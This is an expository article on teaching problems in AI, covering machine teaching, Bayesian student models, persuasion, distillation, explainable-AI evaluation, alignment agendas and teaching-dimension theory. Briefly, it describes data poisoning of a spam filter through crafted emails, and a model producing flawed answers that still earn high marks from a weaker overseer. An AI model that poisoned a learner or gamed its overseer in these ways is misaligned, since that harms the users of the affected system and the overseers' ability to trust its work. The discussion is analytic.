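# Teaching problems in AI: tasks where one agent must change what another believes

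## What a teaching problem is

A teaching problem is a task in which one agent knows something and must act so that another agent comes to know it too. Success depends on what the second agent believes or can do afterwards, so a tutoring program that prints a flawless proof has failed if the pupil still cannot do the next exercise. The teacher is the agent that knows, the student is the agent whose beliefs are to change, and the target is whatever the teacher wants the student to acquire (a concept, a skill, a goal, a statistical model). People and programs can be teachers or students. The more familiar task in artificial intelligence is the learning problem, where a system has to improve its own model from data. *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, by Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, distinguishes the two problems by the surroundings each agent deals with. A learner deals with some part of the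 world, while a teacher deals with a part that includes a learner and must change what that learner knows.

Biologists also define teaching by its results, since nobody can ask an ant what it intends. Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Lessons from animal teaching*, adopt with one caveat a definition by Caro and Hauser. On that definition an animal teaches if it changes its behaviour only in front of a naive observer, gets no immediate benefit from doing so, and the observer learns something sooner than it otherwise would. Take the ant *Temnothorax albipennis*. A forager that has found food can pick up a nest-mate and carry it there, or it can lead the nest-mate on foot, hurrying on only when the follower taps it with its antennae. Leading makes the forager's own trip about four times as long. Carrying is more efficient, but the passenger typically travels upside down and facing backwards,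 and almost certainly learns nothing about the route. Either way the second ant reaches the food, but only leading could leave it able to make the trip alone. (Nobody had tested that directly when Hoppitt and colleagues wrote; they infer the learning from the fairly direct way followers take home.)

### One threshold, learned and taught

Suppose there is a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. Every point below it is labelled "no" and every point at or above it is labelled "yes", like exam marks on either side of a pass mark. The task is to locate the threshold to within 0.001. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) use this case to compare learning with teaching in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. They assume that the labels are never wrong and that the learner is consistent, meaning that it settles on some threshold that agrees with every example so far.

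A passive learner receives random examples. If n examples are scattered over the interval, the typical gap between neighbours is 1/n, and the threshold could be anywhere in the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Reducing the error to 0.001 therefore takes about 1,000 examples.

An active learner chooses the points it asks about, so it can do a binary search. It asks about 0.5, and if the answer is "yes", the threshold cannot be above 0.5, so it asks about 0.25 next, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original length. Needing fewer labels matters because labeling takes time and money. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) cites the image collection ImageNet, whose roughly 15 million labels took 48,940 annotators more than two years.

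A teacher knows where the threshold is. If it is 0.3, the teacher shows the student 0.2995 with the label "no" and 0.3005 with the label "yes", and any student consistent with both examples is now within 0.001 of the truth. Two examples are also enough for an error of a millionth if the teacher moves them closer together.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) uses bits to measure how much knowing the answer helps, where one bit is a halving of the remaining possibilities. A learner that picks its own yes-or-no questions does not know which answers will come back, so it gains at most one bit per question on average. A lopsided question can yield more if the surprising answer comes back, but that answer is improbable. A teacher has no such limit, because it knows the answer beforehand. In the lesson above, the example at 0.2995 rules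 out the bottom 30% of the interval, which is worth about half a bit. The example at 0.3005 then rules out all but a thousandth of the original interval, which is worth about nine and a half bits. Together, the two examples provide the ten bits that the active learner needed ten queries to get. An active learner would have learned just as much by asking about the same two points, but it had no reason to choose them.

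The threshold example overstates the advantage of teaching because it has one dimension and no noise, and the teacher knows exactly how the student will react. Mirenzi and Admoni also ran simulations in which the target was a set of 10 to 30 preference weights. A teacher with perfect knowledge of the student's state needed about half as many rounds as a student choosing its own queries. That is a smaller saving than in the threshold example, where the teacher needed 2 examples and the student needed 10 queries.

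*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) distinguishes active learning from machine teaching only by who selects the examples. The learner selects them in active learning, while in machine teaching a teacher selects them with a particular learner in mind. Xiaojin Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines machine teaching as the search for the best training set, given a learning algorithm and a target. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests machines giving lessons, when the teacher may be a person.

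### Why teach what is already known

A teacher who knows the answer may still have to use examples, because she can't always copy the answer into the learner. Between two copies of the same program, examples would be unnecessary because you could just copy the file. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who wants her students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows the correct boundaries but can't write them directly into her students' minds. She can choose which rocks to show them, and if she has a good idea of how students generalise from samples, she can choose well.

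Sometimes the teacher cannot write the target down. Someone who wants a program to extract certain facts from web pages may recognise every correct passage on sight but be unable to state the rule for finding them. Bieger and colleagues argue that teaching an AI system is often more natural than programming it when the designers cannot state their knowledge precisely enough to program it, or when the machine stores knowledge in a form they cannot read.

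The teacher has to convey the target through some channel (rocks, words, demonstrations), and what the student concludes depends on how the student learns. Zhu and colleagues compare this to sending a coded message to a decoder that the sender cannot alter. They write the choice of message as an optimisation problem that weighs the student's remaining error against the effort the lesson takes.

The decoder, here the student, is usually idealised as following Bayes' rule. The student starts with a probability for each way the world might be (the prior). When evidence arrives, it multiplies each probability by how likely that evidence would be if the world were that way, then rescales the results so they add up to one. In symbols, P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w), where w is a state of the world and u is what somebody said or showed.

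*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) applies Bayes' rule to a juror. To use illustrative numbers, if she gives guilt even odds and the prosecutor calls a single circumstantial witness whose testimony is twice as likely if the defendant is guilty, her probability of guilt rises to two thirds. But she may also think that a prosecutor with a guilty defendant would nearly always have stronger evidence. If she expects a case to rest on this one witness in 10% of trials of guilty people and 40% of trials of innocent people, the same testimony lowers her probability of guilt to one fifth. A teacher therefore needs a student model, which is its own picture of what the student believes and how the student updates. If that model is wrong, a lesson can move the student's belief in the wrong direction.

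### Who teaches whom

In some teaching problems, a person teaches other people, as the geologist does in her classroom. Zhu and colleagues don't cover traditional schooling, though they think it could use their results.

People also teach machines. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 participants teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each participant built two table settings, a better one and a worse one, and the robot used the pair to learn a reward function. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for how well they turned out, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more; the reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers. Usually, when a machine learns such a function from people, it picks the comparisons and the person only answers. Researchers call that person a teacher too, but Mirenzi and Admoni point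 out that the role is that of a passive oracle.

*Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a friendly case between two machines. A teacher program infers a learner program's goal and how much it can perceive, then picks a demonstration that shows enough to help without taking more effort than necessary. Zhu and colleagues also count data poisoning, a hostile case, as machine teaching. An attacker who knows how a spam filter adapts sends it crafted emails until its threshold has drifted far enough to let the real spam through. Mathematically, the attacker is the filter's teacher, and the formalism does not require the target to be true or good for the student.

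In the remaining case, machines teach people. Classic examples are computer tutors that choose practice problems and flashcard programs that schedule word reviews. These older tutors mostly selected items from a pool, but large language models can explain, quiz and respond to objections. Large language models are neural networks that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

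This last pairing also matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of that effort relies on an overseer, the person or system that judges an AI system's work and decides what to accept. When the work goes beyond what the overseer understands, the overseer must learn more before judging it, and the AI system that did the work may be the only available teacher.

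### Explanation, exposition and persuasion

Teaching can happen without explanation, though in everyday speech "teach" often just means "explain". Neither the threshold lesson nor a tray of rocks contains any explanation. Bieger and colleagues list explanation as one teaching technique among several, along with demonstration, coaching, simplifying the task, giving rewards and choosing the situations a learner meets. They imagine a chess teacher who does not know that his pupil is deaf. He explains aloud, sees that the pupil isn't following, and switches to another method. His explanation may have been excellent, but it taught the pupil nothing, and he could only find that out by looking at the pupil.

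Exposition means making a fixed text or other artefact that has to teach without anyone there to answer questions. This is harder than tutoring in one respect, because the writer must foresee every confusion. But it is far more useful for teaching many people, since each extra reader adds almost no work, while tutoring a thousand people takes a great many knowledgeable tutors. Readers differ, though, and Zhu and colleagues note that a single teaching set generally cannot teach a mixed group perfectly, even when the teacher knows exactly how each member learns. The two threshold examples are in effect a very short exposition, which the teacher can fix beforehand only because it knows everything relevant about the student. A teacher that knows less has to probe, for instance by asking the student to predict the label of a new item, and adjust the next example to the answer.

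Persuasion is harder to tell apart from teaching because the two can look identical from the outside. Barnett and colleagues formalise the difference. Their informative speaker picks the utterance that maximises the listener's probability for the *true* state of the world, while their persuader maximises it for a *desired* state, whether or not that state is true. The rest of the formula is the same, and a speaker can mix both aims in any proportion.

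Researchers also score persuasion and teaching differently. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), people rate a proposition from 0 to 100, and the persuader then has to argue against whichever way they lean. The score is how far the rating moves in the persuader's assigned direction, so moving someone from 30 to 50 earns 20 points whether or not the proposition is true. Teaching is measured by learning gain, the student's improvement on new questions answered without the teacher's help. A persuader can argue for something true, and a good teacher sometimes has to argue, but the two tasks differ in which change in belief counts as success.

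Listeners also consider how a speaker chooses evidence. Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game involving five hidden sticks. One contestant earned a reward if the judge decided that the sticks averaged more than five inches, the other if the judge decided on less, and each could reveal a single stick. Of the 723 participants, 485 expected a contestant to show the strongest stick available. When these participants acted as judges and saw a stick only an inch past the midpoint in the contestant's favor, they moved away from the contestant's claim, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238, who didn't expect the strongest stick, stayed near neutral at 50.1.

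### The "teacher" in distillation

Knowledge distillation, a machine learning technique, also uses the words "teacher" and "student", but it involves little teaching. Engineers train a small network (the student) to copy the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), usually because the small one needs less computation to run. The large network does not pick examples to suit the small one, and usually nothing in the process models what the small one believes. *Tailoring Instructions to Student's Learning Levels Boosts Knowledge Distillation* (2023) and *Knowledge Distillation with Adapted Weight* (2025) both describe the ordinary method as limited because the teacher's parameters stay fixed, whatever the student does.

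The copying is also less exact than the name suggests. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that students' predictions often differed surprisingly from their teachers', even when the students had the capacity to match them perfectly. Closer copies did not always do better on new data either, so a student can imitate its teacher more closely without learning the subject better.

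Some variants do respond to the student. Online distillation trains both networks at once, so the guidance changes as the student learns. Meta distillation adjusts the teacher according to how well the student generalises, which makes it a teaching problem in the full sense, since the measure of success is now the student's later performance. But a teacher network whose only supervision comes from its student can get worse at the task itself, according to *Tailoring Instructions to Student's Learning Levels Boosts Knowledge Distillation*.

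## How much AI research has studied teaching, and why not more

In 2017, Bieger and colleagues argued that AI researchers had worked mostly on building systems that learn, and far less on how to teach them. Researchers on many projects had improvised their own ways to help their systems learn, but there was no general account of which methods work on which learners. Human teaching draws on disciplines such as educational science and developmental psychology, and Bieger and colleagues wanted a counterpart for machines, which they named artificial pedagogy. They also warned that it could not simply borrow theories of human teaching, because those assume a human mind. For example, a teacher can explain electricity to a child by comparing it to water in a pipe, but the comparison would not help a program that cannot reason by analogy.

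Yuan and Zhu (2023) made much the same complaint six years later in *Communicative Learning*. (This is Song-Chun Zhu, not the Xiaojin Zhu of machine teaching.) They compared the learner in most machine learning methods to a scientist who has to work out the laws of nature from whatever they happen to observe, whereas people usually learn from somebody who is trying to help them. They acknowledged that researchers had recently started to model helpful teachers, but the students in that work were mostly very simple or had only a small set of possible concepts to choose from.

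The mathematical theory of learning tends to leave out the teacher by definition. In its best-known framework, Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" learning, the learner receives random examples, and the theorist works out how many it needs before its error is probably below some limit. The framework has no place for the two well-chosen examples that located the hidden threshold, because nobody in it chooses examples. Bieger and colleagues complain that such theory is mostly about the number of interactions a learner has, when a teacher also needs to know what those interactions should contain.

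Bieger and colleagues don't support their claim with a count of papers, and both works use it to introduce a framework of their own, so it is closer to informed opinion than measurement. The claim is also mostly about teaching machines. Neglect of teaching people would show up elsewhere, such as in research whose whole purpose is to make people understand something.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

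Explainable AI research tries to show people why a model produced a given output. Its methods include pictures of what a network responds to, written explanations, and counterfactuals, such as telling a loan applicant that the bank's model would have approved her if her income had been slightly higher. These methods work only if they help someone understand the model better. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) checked how many papers offer evidence that their methods do this.

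The researchers spent three months with a professional librarian refining searches of Scopus, a large database of research papers. A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning" returned 18,254 papers. Narrowing the search to papers that also mentioned terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" left 253. Three people scored each of these papers. Sixteen were off topic, 109 included no test with people, and 128 included one. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, the figure behind the paper's title.

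That figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues scored only the 253 papers that matched the second search, which required a word like "human" or "user" just before one of a short list of words such as "test", "trial", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 40 participants" would count as having no human evidence unless another phrase matched. The 18,254 papers are also a very broad group, and Suh and colleagues accept that a finer search might shrink it.

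They reply that even a tenfold error would only raise the rate to 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five tested its method with users, nearly thirty times the headline rate. Another survey they cite found user tests in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. One in five is probably a better estimate than one in a hundred, at least for leading conferences, but it is still low for a field that aims to help people understand.

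Of the scored papers that were on topic, 46% ran no tests with people, even though their titles or abstracts mentioned human evaluation or feedback. Some claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Others compared the machine's output with labels that people had supplied earlier, which checks whether the output matches people's judgments, but not whether people understand the machine.

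Of the 128 papers that did involve people, many only had participants say whether they found the method explainable, or compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. Many recruited college students, although the intended users might be pilots or doctors, and thirteen did not report how many people took part. A person can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Suh and colleagues point to earlier work in which experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood methods they had helped to design. They did not count how many of the papers they scored measured learning gain, but it must be fewer than 128.

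### Teaching in the alignment agendas

Alignment researchers regularly publish lists of problems they want others to work on. If they considered teaching people a research problem of its own, it should appear on those lists.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, funds outside research through its Alignment Project and sorts the open problems by academic discipline. Teaching would fit most naturally in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, which describes an AI model that knows more about a task than the people whose ratings train it. To train the model well despite the raters' biases, limited attention and flawed reasoning, UK AISI suggests giving more weight to confident ratings, pooling several raters, letting them discuss, giving them more time, or having two copies of the model argue in front of them. Most of these ideas try to get better judgments from the raters without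 changing what they know.

One of the questions comes closer to teaching. UK AISI asks whether people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones if they can question the model that gave them. People who ask good questions may well learn something, but the study would measure only whether they judge the current answer correctly while they can still consult the model. A teaching experiment would test whether they could judge the next answer alone. UK AISI also notes that people who audit automated AI research will often not know the code, and it proposes trials of AI tools to help them. Such a tool could teach auditors how the code works or just point to a suspicious line, and the proposal covers both without distinguishing between them.

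UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes machine teaching without naming it. One established topic it covers is curriculum learning, which means training a model on material in a deliberate order, often with easy examples first, and UK AISI asks how much the model's final behaviour depends on that order. Among questions on which it knows of no prior work, UK AISI also asks whether somebody with a specification of the model they want could construct the training data that would produce it. This is very close to the problem that Zhu and colleagues set out in 2018, which includes the case where the teacher specifies how well the student should perform rather than what its parameters should be. UK AISI has enormous bodies of text in mind, and results about thresholds do not carry over to those. Still, its claim of no prior work suggests that the machine teaching literature is not well known even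 to people who could use it.

Another question in *Learning Theory* is about AI systems that may decline to answer. For these systems, UK AISI does want a guarantee that "the overseer learns as much as possible", though it uses the phrase only in passing.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* has headings for evaluating models, understanding how they work internally, monitoring them and making them robust to attack, but none for improving what people understand. The nearest is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the overseer to judge reliably. Anthropic compares the danger to a student who is tested by a less intelligent teacher and learns to write answers that get high marks, even though the student knows they are flawed. Its suggested remedies include using AI assistants to improve the marking, hoping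 that a model will generalise well from imperfect marks, and looking inside the model for signs of honesty. The AI assistants might also educate the teacher to some extent while helping with the marking.

The 2025 edition of Arb Research's yearly review of technical AI safety work includes debate, which relies on true claims being easier to argue for than false ones, and tools that use AI to explain what other AI systems are doing. Both help an overseer only if she can follow the argument or the explanation. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, sorts the reviewed agendas by problem. It lists 26 for the danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and none for the danger that the plans needed to solve alignment will be too complex for people to verify.

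That zero is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. The thirteen problems come from a list that David Dalrymple drew up in 2023, and the problem with no agendas covers only plans needed to avert catastrophe. The list has no entry for ordinary work that an overseer fails to follow, so no agenda could be counted as addressing it. The closest entry, which has three agendas, is a gap in intelligence so wide that people could not meaningfully negotiate with a superintelligence.

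Casper and Mindermann (2026) give a more recent list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They warn that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so the people in charge "may struggle to understand and verify" the oversight. They call for evaluations that models cannot easily undermine and for ways to verify oversight by AI systems. No section heading in the main report mentions teaching or human understanding, though a companion report on AI agents includes legibility and human oversight among its ten principles.

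The lack of a heading for teaching in these lists is only weak evidence that researchers neglect it. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* warns readers not to take the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance, and invites proposals on problems it does not list. Anthropic calls its list a "tasting menu". Somebody could study teaching under either list and describe it as scalable oversight. The lists are better evidence that alignment researchers think of people as judges whose mistakes they have to correct for, and hardly ever as students.

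### Why teaching is harder to study

Researchers can evaluate a learner on a fixed dataset, but to evaluate a teacher they need a student, because the quality of a lesson depends on what the student makes of it. To compare two image classifiers, a researcher runs both on the same 10,000 labelled pictures, which takes few resources and lets any other laboratory repeat the comparison. To compare lessons for a student that is a program, the researcher may have to train it afresh for each one, and a teacher who picks 10 examples from a pool of 1,000 can choose among more than 10^23 sets. This difficulty may have steered researchers away from teaching, though that is an argument rather than a measured result. It fits Suh and colleagues' observation that papers proposing an explanation method without trying it on people nearly always report how well the algorithm performed, which researchers can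 measure with a dataset.

Human students are also harder to study because a pupil who has understood fractions from one version of a lesson cannot fairly test another. Comparing ten versions with 50 pupils each takes 500 pupils who have not yet learned the topic. When the student is a program, the researcher can restore a saved copy and start again. This convenience may have led researchers to study programs instead, although that is again a guess about their motives.

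There is a little evidence that human studies are hard to arrange. Suh and colleagues say that domain experts can be difficult to assemble, and suggest this is one reason a number of the papers they scored used only two or three. They give no costs or durations. Expense cannot be the only reason, since some authors thought a test unnecessary. They assumed an explanation was obviously clear because it was short or in ordinary language.

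Machine teaching meets a similar objection, that nothing is left to study if the teacher already knows the target. Zhu and colleagues devote a section of their overview to this objection and tell readers to go beyond "the machine learning mentality". They probably wouldn't have done so if nobody raised it, so the problem likely looks trivial to many researchers at first sight. But that doesn't make it likely that this impression has kept them from working on it.

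The best documented possible reason is that early theory assumed a fully known student. *The Other Side of the Coin* (1988) reports that programs that learned concepts from examples generally needed a teacher who understood both the subject and some of the program's internal workings. Each program searched through possible concepts, and the search was usually hopeless unless the teacher picked the right examples and, for some programs, presented them in the right order. Later theory also required the teacher to know the student. In the classic mathematical treatment, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the teacher knows every hypothesis the student might hold and knows that the student drops exactly those that conflict with the examples.

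Nobody can supply such a description of a schoolchild or an overseer, so a theory that requires one is of little use in a classroom, and researchers who care about human students have a good reason to ignore it. The assumption had loosened by 2018, when Zhu and colleagues discussed students that the teacher knows only partly or not at all. But in 2023 Yuan and Zhu still described the learner models in machine teaching as simple. The assumption is documented, but its effect on what other people chose to study is an inference.

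### What the claim of neglect leaves out

In 1988, *The Other Side of the Coin* already treated the teacher as the main thing that made learning from examples feasible. It also reported that programs which required more from their teachers could learn more sophisticated concepts. Yuan and Zhu describe the current approach as using big data for small tasks. Together, the two suggest that machine learning researchers had considered careful teachers but found a way to manage without them once they had enough data.

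For more than half a century, researchers have also been building programs that teach people. Jaime Carbonell's SCHOLAR, from 1970, quizzed students on South American geography and answered their questions. In the 1980s, John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built tutors for geometry and for the programming language Lisp. The tutors compared each step a student took with a model of how people solve such problems, and intervened when the student went wrong. Later tutors kept a running estimate of which skills each student had mastered. More recently, developers have started training large language models as tutors and trying them in classrooms.

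Zhu and colleagues count computer tutors as machine teaching. They suggest that a program could take over the geologist's lesson. It would use a psychological model of how people categorize things to choose rocks that prepare students for a later test, which is clearly a teaching problem.

Curriculum learning is a long-running line of research on teaching machines, and it has some theory behind it. Zhu and colleagues cite a result for perceptrons, which are simple classifiers that correct themselves after each mistake. The guarantees on how fast a perceptron converges are much better if it sees examples far from the decision boundary before examples near it. But not all curriculum learning involves a teacher who adapts to the student, because an easy-to-hard order can help even if nobody checks what the student has learned so far.

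Robotics researchers have their own tradition of teaching by demonstration. Mitchell, Garrod and colleagues formally describe interactive task learning, in which a person might teach a robot to grasp an unfamiliar object, or tell a phone how to reach a friend in an emergency. Their description covers what teacher and learner both know and how they communicate, which is much of what Bieger and colleagues asked for. Bieger and colleagues name the AGI Preschool and the School for AI, from the company GoodAI, as two fairly complete curricula for general-purpose AI systems.

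AI researchers have studied teaching, though probably far less than they have studied learning. The people who say there is a gap have not measured it. The claim that researchers neglect teaching is most convincing where the students are people but the stated purpose is not education. People who build tutors for schools expect to test the pupils, but people who build explanation methods often test no one. Alignment researchers are more likely to ask whether an overseer reached the right verdict than whether she learned enough to reach the next one by herself.

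## Choosing examples for a learner whose algorithm is known

If a teacher knows exactly how a student learns, she can work out what any lesson would do before she gives it, and search through the possible lessons for the best one. Zhu and colleagues write this search as an optimisation problem with two levels:

minimise, over teaching sets D: TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D)

subject to: θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

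D is the teaching set, the examples the teacher shows. The student runs its own algorithm, MachineLearning, on D and produces the model θ̂ (theta-hat). TeachingRisk measures how unsatisfactory that model is. In the simplest version it is the squared distance between θ̂ and the target, θ*, but it can also be the student's error rate on a set of test questions. TeachingCost is usually the number of examples, though for human students it can reflect how tiring each one is. The number η (eta) weights TeachingCost against TeachingRisk, so a teacher with a large η accepts more error to use fewer examples.

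The student's algorithm is usually an optimisation too, since most learning programs look for the model that best fits their data. So for each data set the teacher considers, she must solve the student's search over models. She can also do without η, either by minimising the risk within a fixed limit on teaching effort or by finding the lesson that meets a fixed standard of accuracy with the least effort.

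A teacher sometimes does best to show no examples, because even one can take more effort than it is worth. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) considers a student who knows that some numbers come from one of two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1/4 and +1/4, and considers them equally likely. The left curve is the true one. The risk is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the truth, so it starts at 0.69 and would be 0 if the student were certain of the truth. Suppose that the teacher may not show anything more extreme than −1, and that each example carries a penalty of 0.1 for effort (the numbers are illustrative). Her best lesson is to show −1 twice, which raises the student's probability for the left curve to 88%. A third example would raise it to 95%, but that lowers the risk by only 0.08, which is less than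 the penalty. If the penalty were 0.4 per example, it would be best to show none.

The cost term can also change which examples are best. With the hidden threshold, the teacher could make the error as small as she liked by moving her two examples closer together. Zhu adds a cost that grows as the examples get closer, to represent a child or a robot that struggles to tell similar items apart. The best gap is then greater than zero, so the teacher accepts some error in return for examples that the student can distinguish.

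### When the best example is false

Suppose a student is learning the slope θ of a line through the origin, y = θx, and the true slope is 1. Each example is a point with position x and label y. If the student uses ordinary least squares, which picks the slope with the smallest squared error, the single example x = 1, y = 1 is enough to teach the true slope.

Now suppose that the student uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for steep slopes. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, class it as a shrinkage method, meaning that it deliberately makes the estimates smaller and accepts some bias as the price. With one example, the student minimises

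(θx − y)² + λθ²

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives x(θx − y) + λθ = 0, so the student learns

θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ).

With x = 1 and λ = 1, the student learns a slope of 1/2 from the true label of 1. If the teacher instead gives a label of 2, the student learns the correct slope of 1. In general, Zhu and colleagues show that the teacher should add λθ*/x to the true label, which exactly cancels the shrinkage.

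So the best example to teach with can be a false one. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher honest if she must give each example the label the target gives it, and lying if she can pair any example with any label. The lying teacher in the ridge case wants the student to believe the truth and succeeds, so she isn't a persuader in the earlier sense. The two-level formula scores only the student's resulting belief, not whether the examples are true.

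An honest teacher can still get close to the target. If every label is true, the student's slope is S/(S + 1), where S is the sum of the squared x values. This is always below 1, so no finite set of honest examples reaches the target exactly. But one honest example at x = 10 gives a slope of 100/101, or about 0.99, and 99 honest examples at x = 1 give 99/100. The lie is useful when the teacher can use neither large values of x nor many examples.

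A false label also has to fit the particular student. Imagine a class of two, one with a penalty of 1 and the other with a penalty of 3. If the teacher can show only one example, at x = 1, no label will lead both students to the correct value, 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the teacher could optimise for the worst-off student or for the average one. To minimise the larger error, she would give the label 8/3, from which one student learns 4/3 and the other 2/3. From a correctly labelled example at x = 10, they learn 0.99 and 0.97. When such an example is available, it is better for both students, and the teacher doesn't need to know either penalty.

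The false example does no harm later if the student keeps using the same algorithm. The exaggerated label keeps cancelling the penalty however much honest data the student adds, so the slope stays at exactly 1. But a human student may also remember the example as a fact and repeat it to somebody else. On ethics, Zhu and colleagues say only that lying teachers may raise questions in education. They also note that invented examples may look like nonsense to human students, which is one reason to choose from a pool of real images or documents.

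A teacher who knows the student's algorithm can exploit it using only correctly labeled examples. A hard-margin support vector machine, for instance, separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest example on each side. Two examples are enough to teach it any such boundary, even in a space with a thousand dimensions. The teacher places one on each side, at equal distances from the boundary, so that the line between them crosses it at a right angle. Two examples would not be enough for a student that could choose any boundary between them, because many boundaries with different tilts would fit.

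### Counting examples

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) study a student with no such preferences. The student starts with a list of possible concepts (the concept class) and crosses out every concept that conflicts with an example. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that leaves only that concept on the list. The concept's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the class's teaching dimension is the largest teaching dimension of any concept in it. Finding a smallest teaching set is a special case of the two-level formula, in which the cost is the number of examples and the risk is zero if only the target concept is left and infinite otherwise.

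The teaching dimension is small for some useful classes. Suppose that a parcel has 100 yes-or-no features and is urgent if it has three particular ones, say red, small and stamped. The teacher first shows two urgent parcels that share those three features and differ in the other 97, so the student can see that the 97 are irrelevant. She then shows three non-urgent parcels, each missing just one of the three features, so the student can see that all three are needed. These five examples are enough. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives Goldman and Kearns's general result that the teaching dimension is the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1, where r is the number of relevant features and n is the total.

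For other classes, the teaching dimension is very large. One example is the class containing the empty set and every single-point set drawn from n points. This is like having 1,000 lockers, at most one of which contains a prize. If the prize is in locker 412, the teacher only has to open that locker. If there is no prize, she has to open all 1,000, because each empty locker rules out only one possibility. The teaching dimension is therefore 1 for each single-point set, but n for the empty set and for the class as a whole.

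Yet the locker problem is about as simple as learning problems get by the standard measure for learning from random examples, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of concepts shatters a group of points if, for every way of labelling those points "yes" or "no", some concept in the class matches all the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the class shatters. Any single locker might or might not hold the prize, so the class shatters a group of one. It can't shatter a group of two, because no concept has a prize in both lockers. The VC dimension is therefore 1, however many lockers there are. The number of random examples a student needs to reach a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

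A teacher who knows the answer needs 1,000 examples, while a student with random examples needs only a few, because the two measures use different standards. A student who opens a few lockers at random, finds them empty and guesses that there is no prize is wrong about at most one locker in 1,000. That is good enough for the theory of random examples, but Goldman and Kearns require the student to be certain. Zhu and colleagues report that, in general, the teaching dimension can be arbitrarily larger or smaller than the VC dimension.

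### Recursive teaching

In the locker lesson, the student draws no conclusion from the teacher's choice of locker. A student who knew that the teacher was helping would conclude from a single empty locker that there was no prize, since otherwise the teacher would have opened the locker that held it. In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) used this kind of reasoning to define a measure called the recursive teaching dimension. The teacher and the student first find the concepts with the smallest teaching sets and remove them from the class. They then do the same with the remaining concepts, which now have to be distinguished from fewer others, and continue until the class is empty. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any concept needs at the stage when it is removed.

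In the locker problem, the 1,000 prize concepts go first, with one example each. That leaves "no prize" with no rivals at all, so it needs no examples when its turn comes. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, where the ordinary teaching dimension was 1,000. The teacher and the student don't have to discuss the order beforehand, because each can work it out from the list of concepts. (Whether this counts as teaching or as a secret code depends on what one means by collusion, a subject for the next section.)

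The recursive teaching dimension, unlike the original measure, is closely related to the VC dimension (d). *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) showed that it is at most d for many natural classes, including all classes where d is 1. However, there is a class where it is at least 5/3 of d. Nobody knows whether it is always at most a constant multiple of d. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (Simon, 2025) calls this one of the main open problems about teaching.

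The oldest general upper bound comes from a halving argument. At each step, the teacher picks any point on which the remaining concepts disagree and gives it the label that fewer of them assign, which eliminates at least half of the remaining concepts. After at most log₂|C| steps, where |C| is the number of concepts in the class, only one concept is left, and the chosen examples are a teaching set for it. For a million concepts, that is at most 20 examples. The teacher can't choose which concept survives, but recursive teaching only needs some concept to be easy to teach at each stage.

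This bound grows with the size of the class even when d stays the same. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) reduced the dependence on size from log|C| to log log|C|, but with a factor that grows exponentially in d. Later work removed the dependence on size, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) lowered the bound to a constant times d², which is still the best known. If the conjecture is right, the bound can be lowered to a constant times d.

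*Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) helps explain why progress has stalled. All of these general bounds rely on the same greedy method: choose the k labelled points that leave the fewest concepts, add them to the teaching set, and repeat. The paper constructs a class of rectangles, with VC dimension at most 4, on which the method with k = 1 does no better than halving. For any k from 2 up to a small fraction of d, it gives classes where the teaching set the method builds still grows with the size of the class. These classes do have short teaching sets, which the greedy method misses, so they are not counterexamples to the conjecture. But they show that a better analysis of the greedy method with small k will not prove it.

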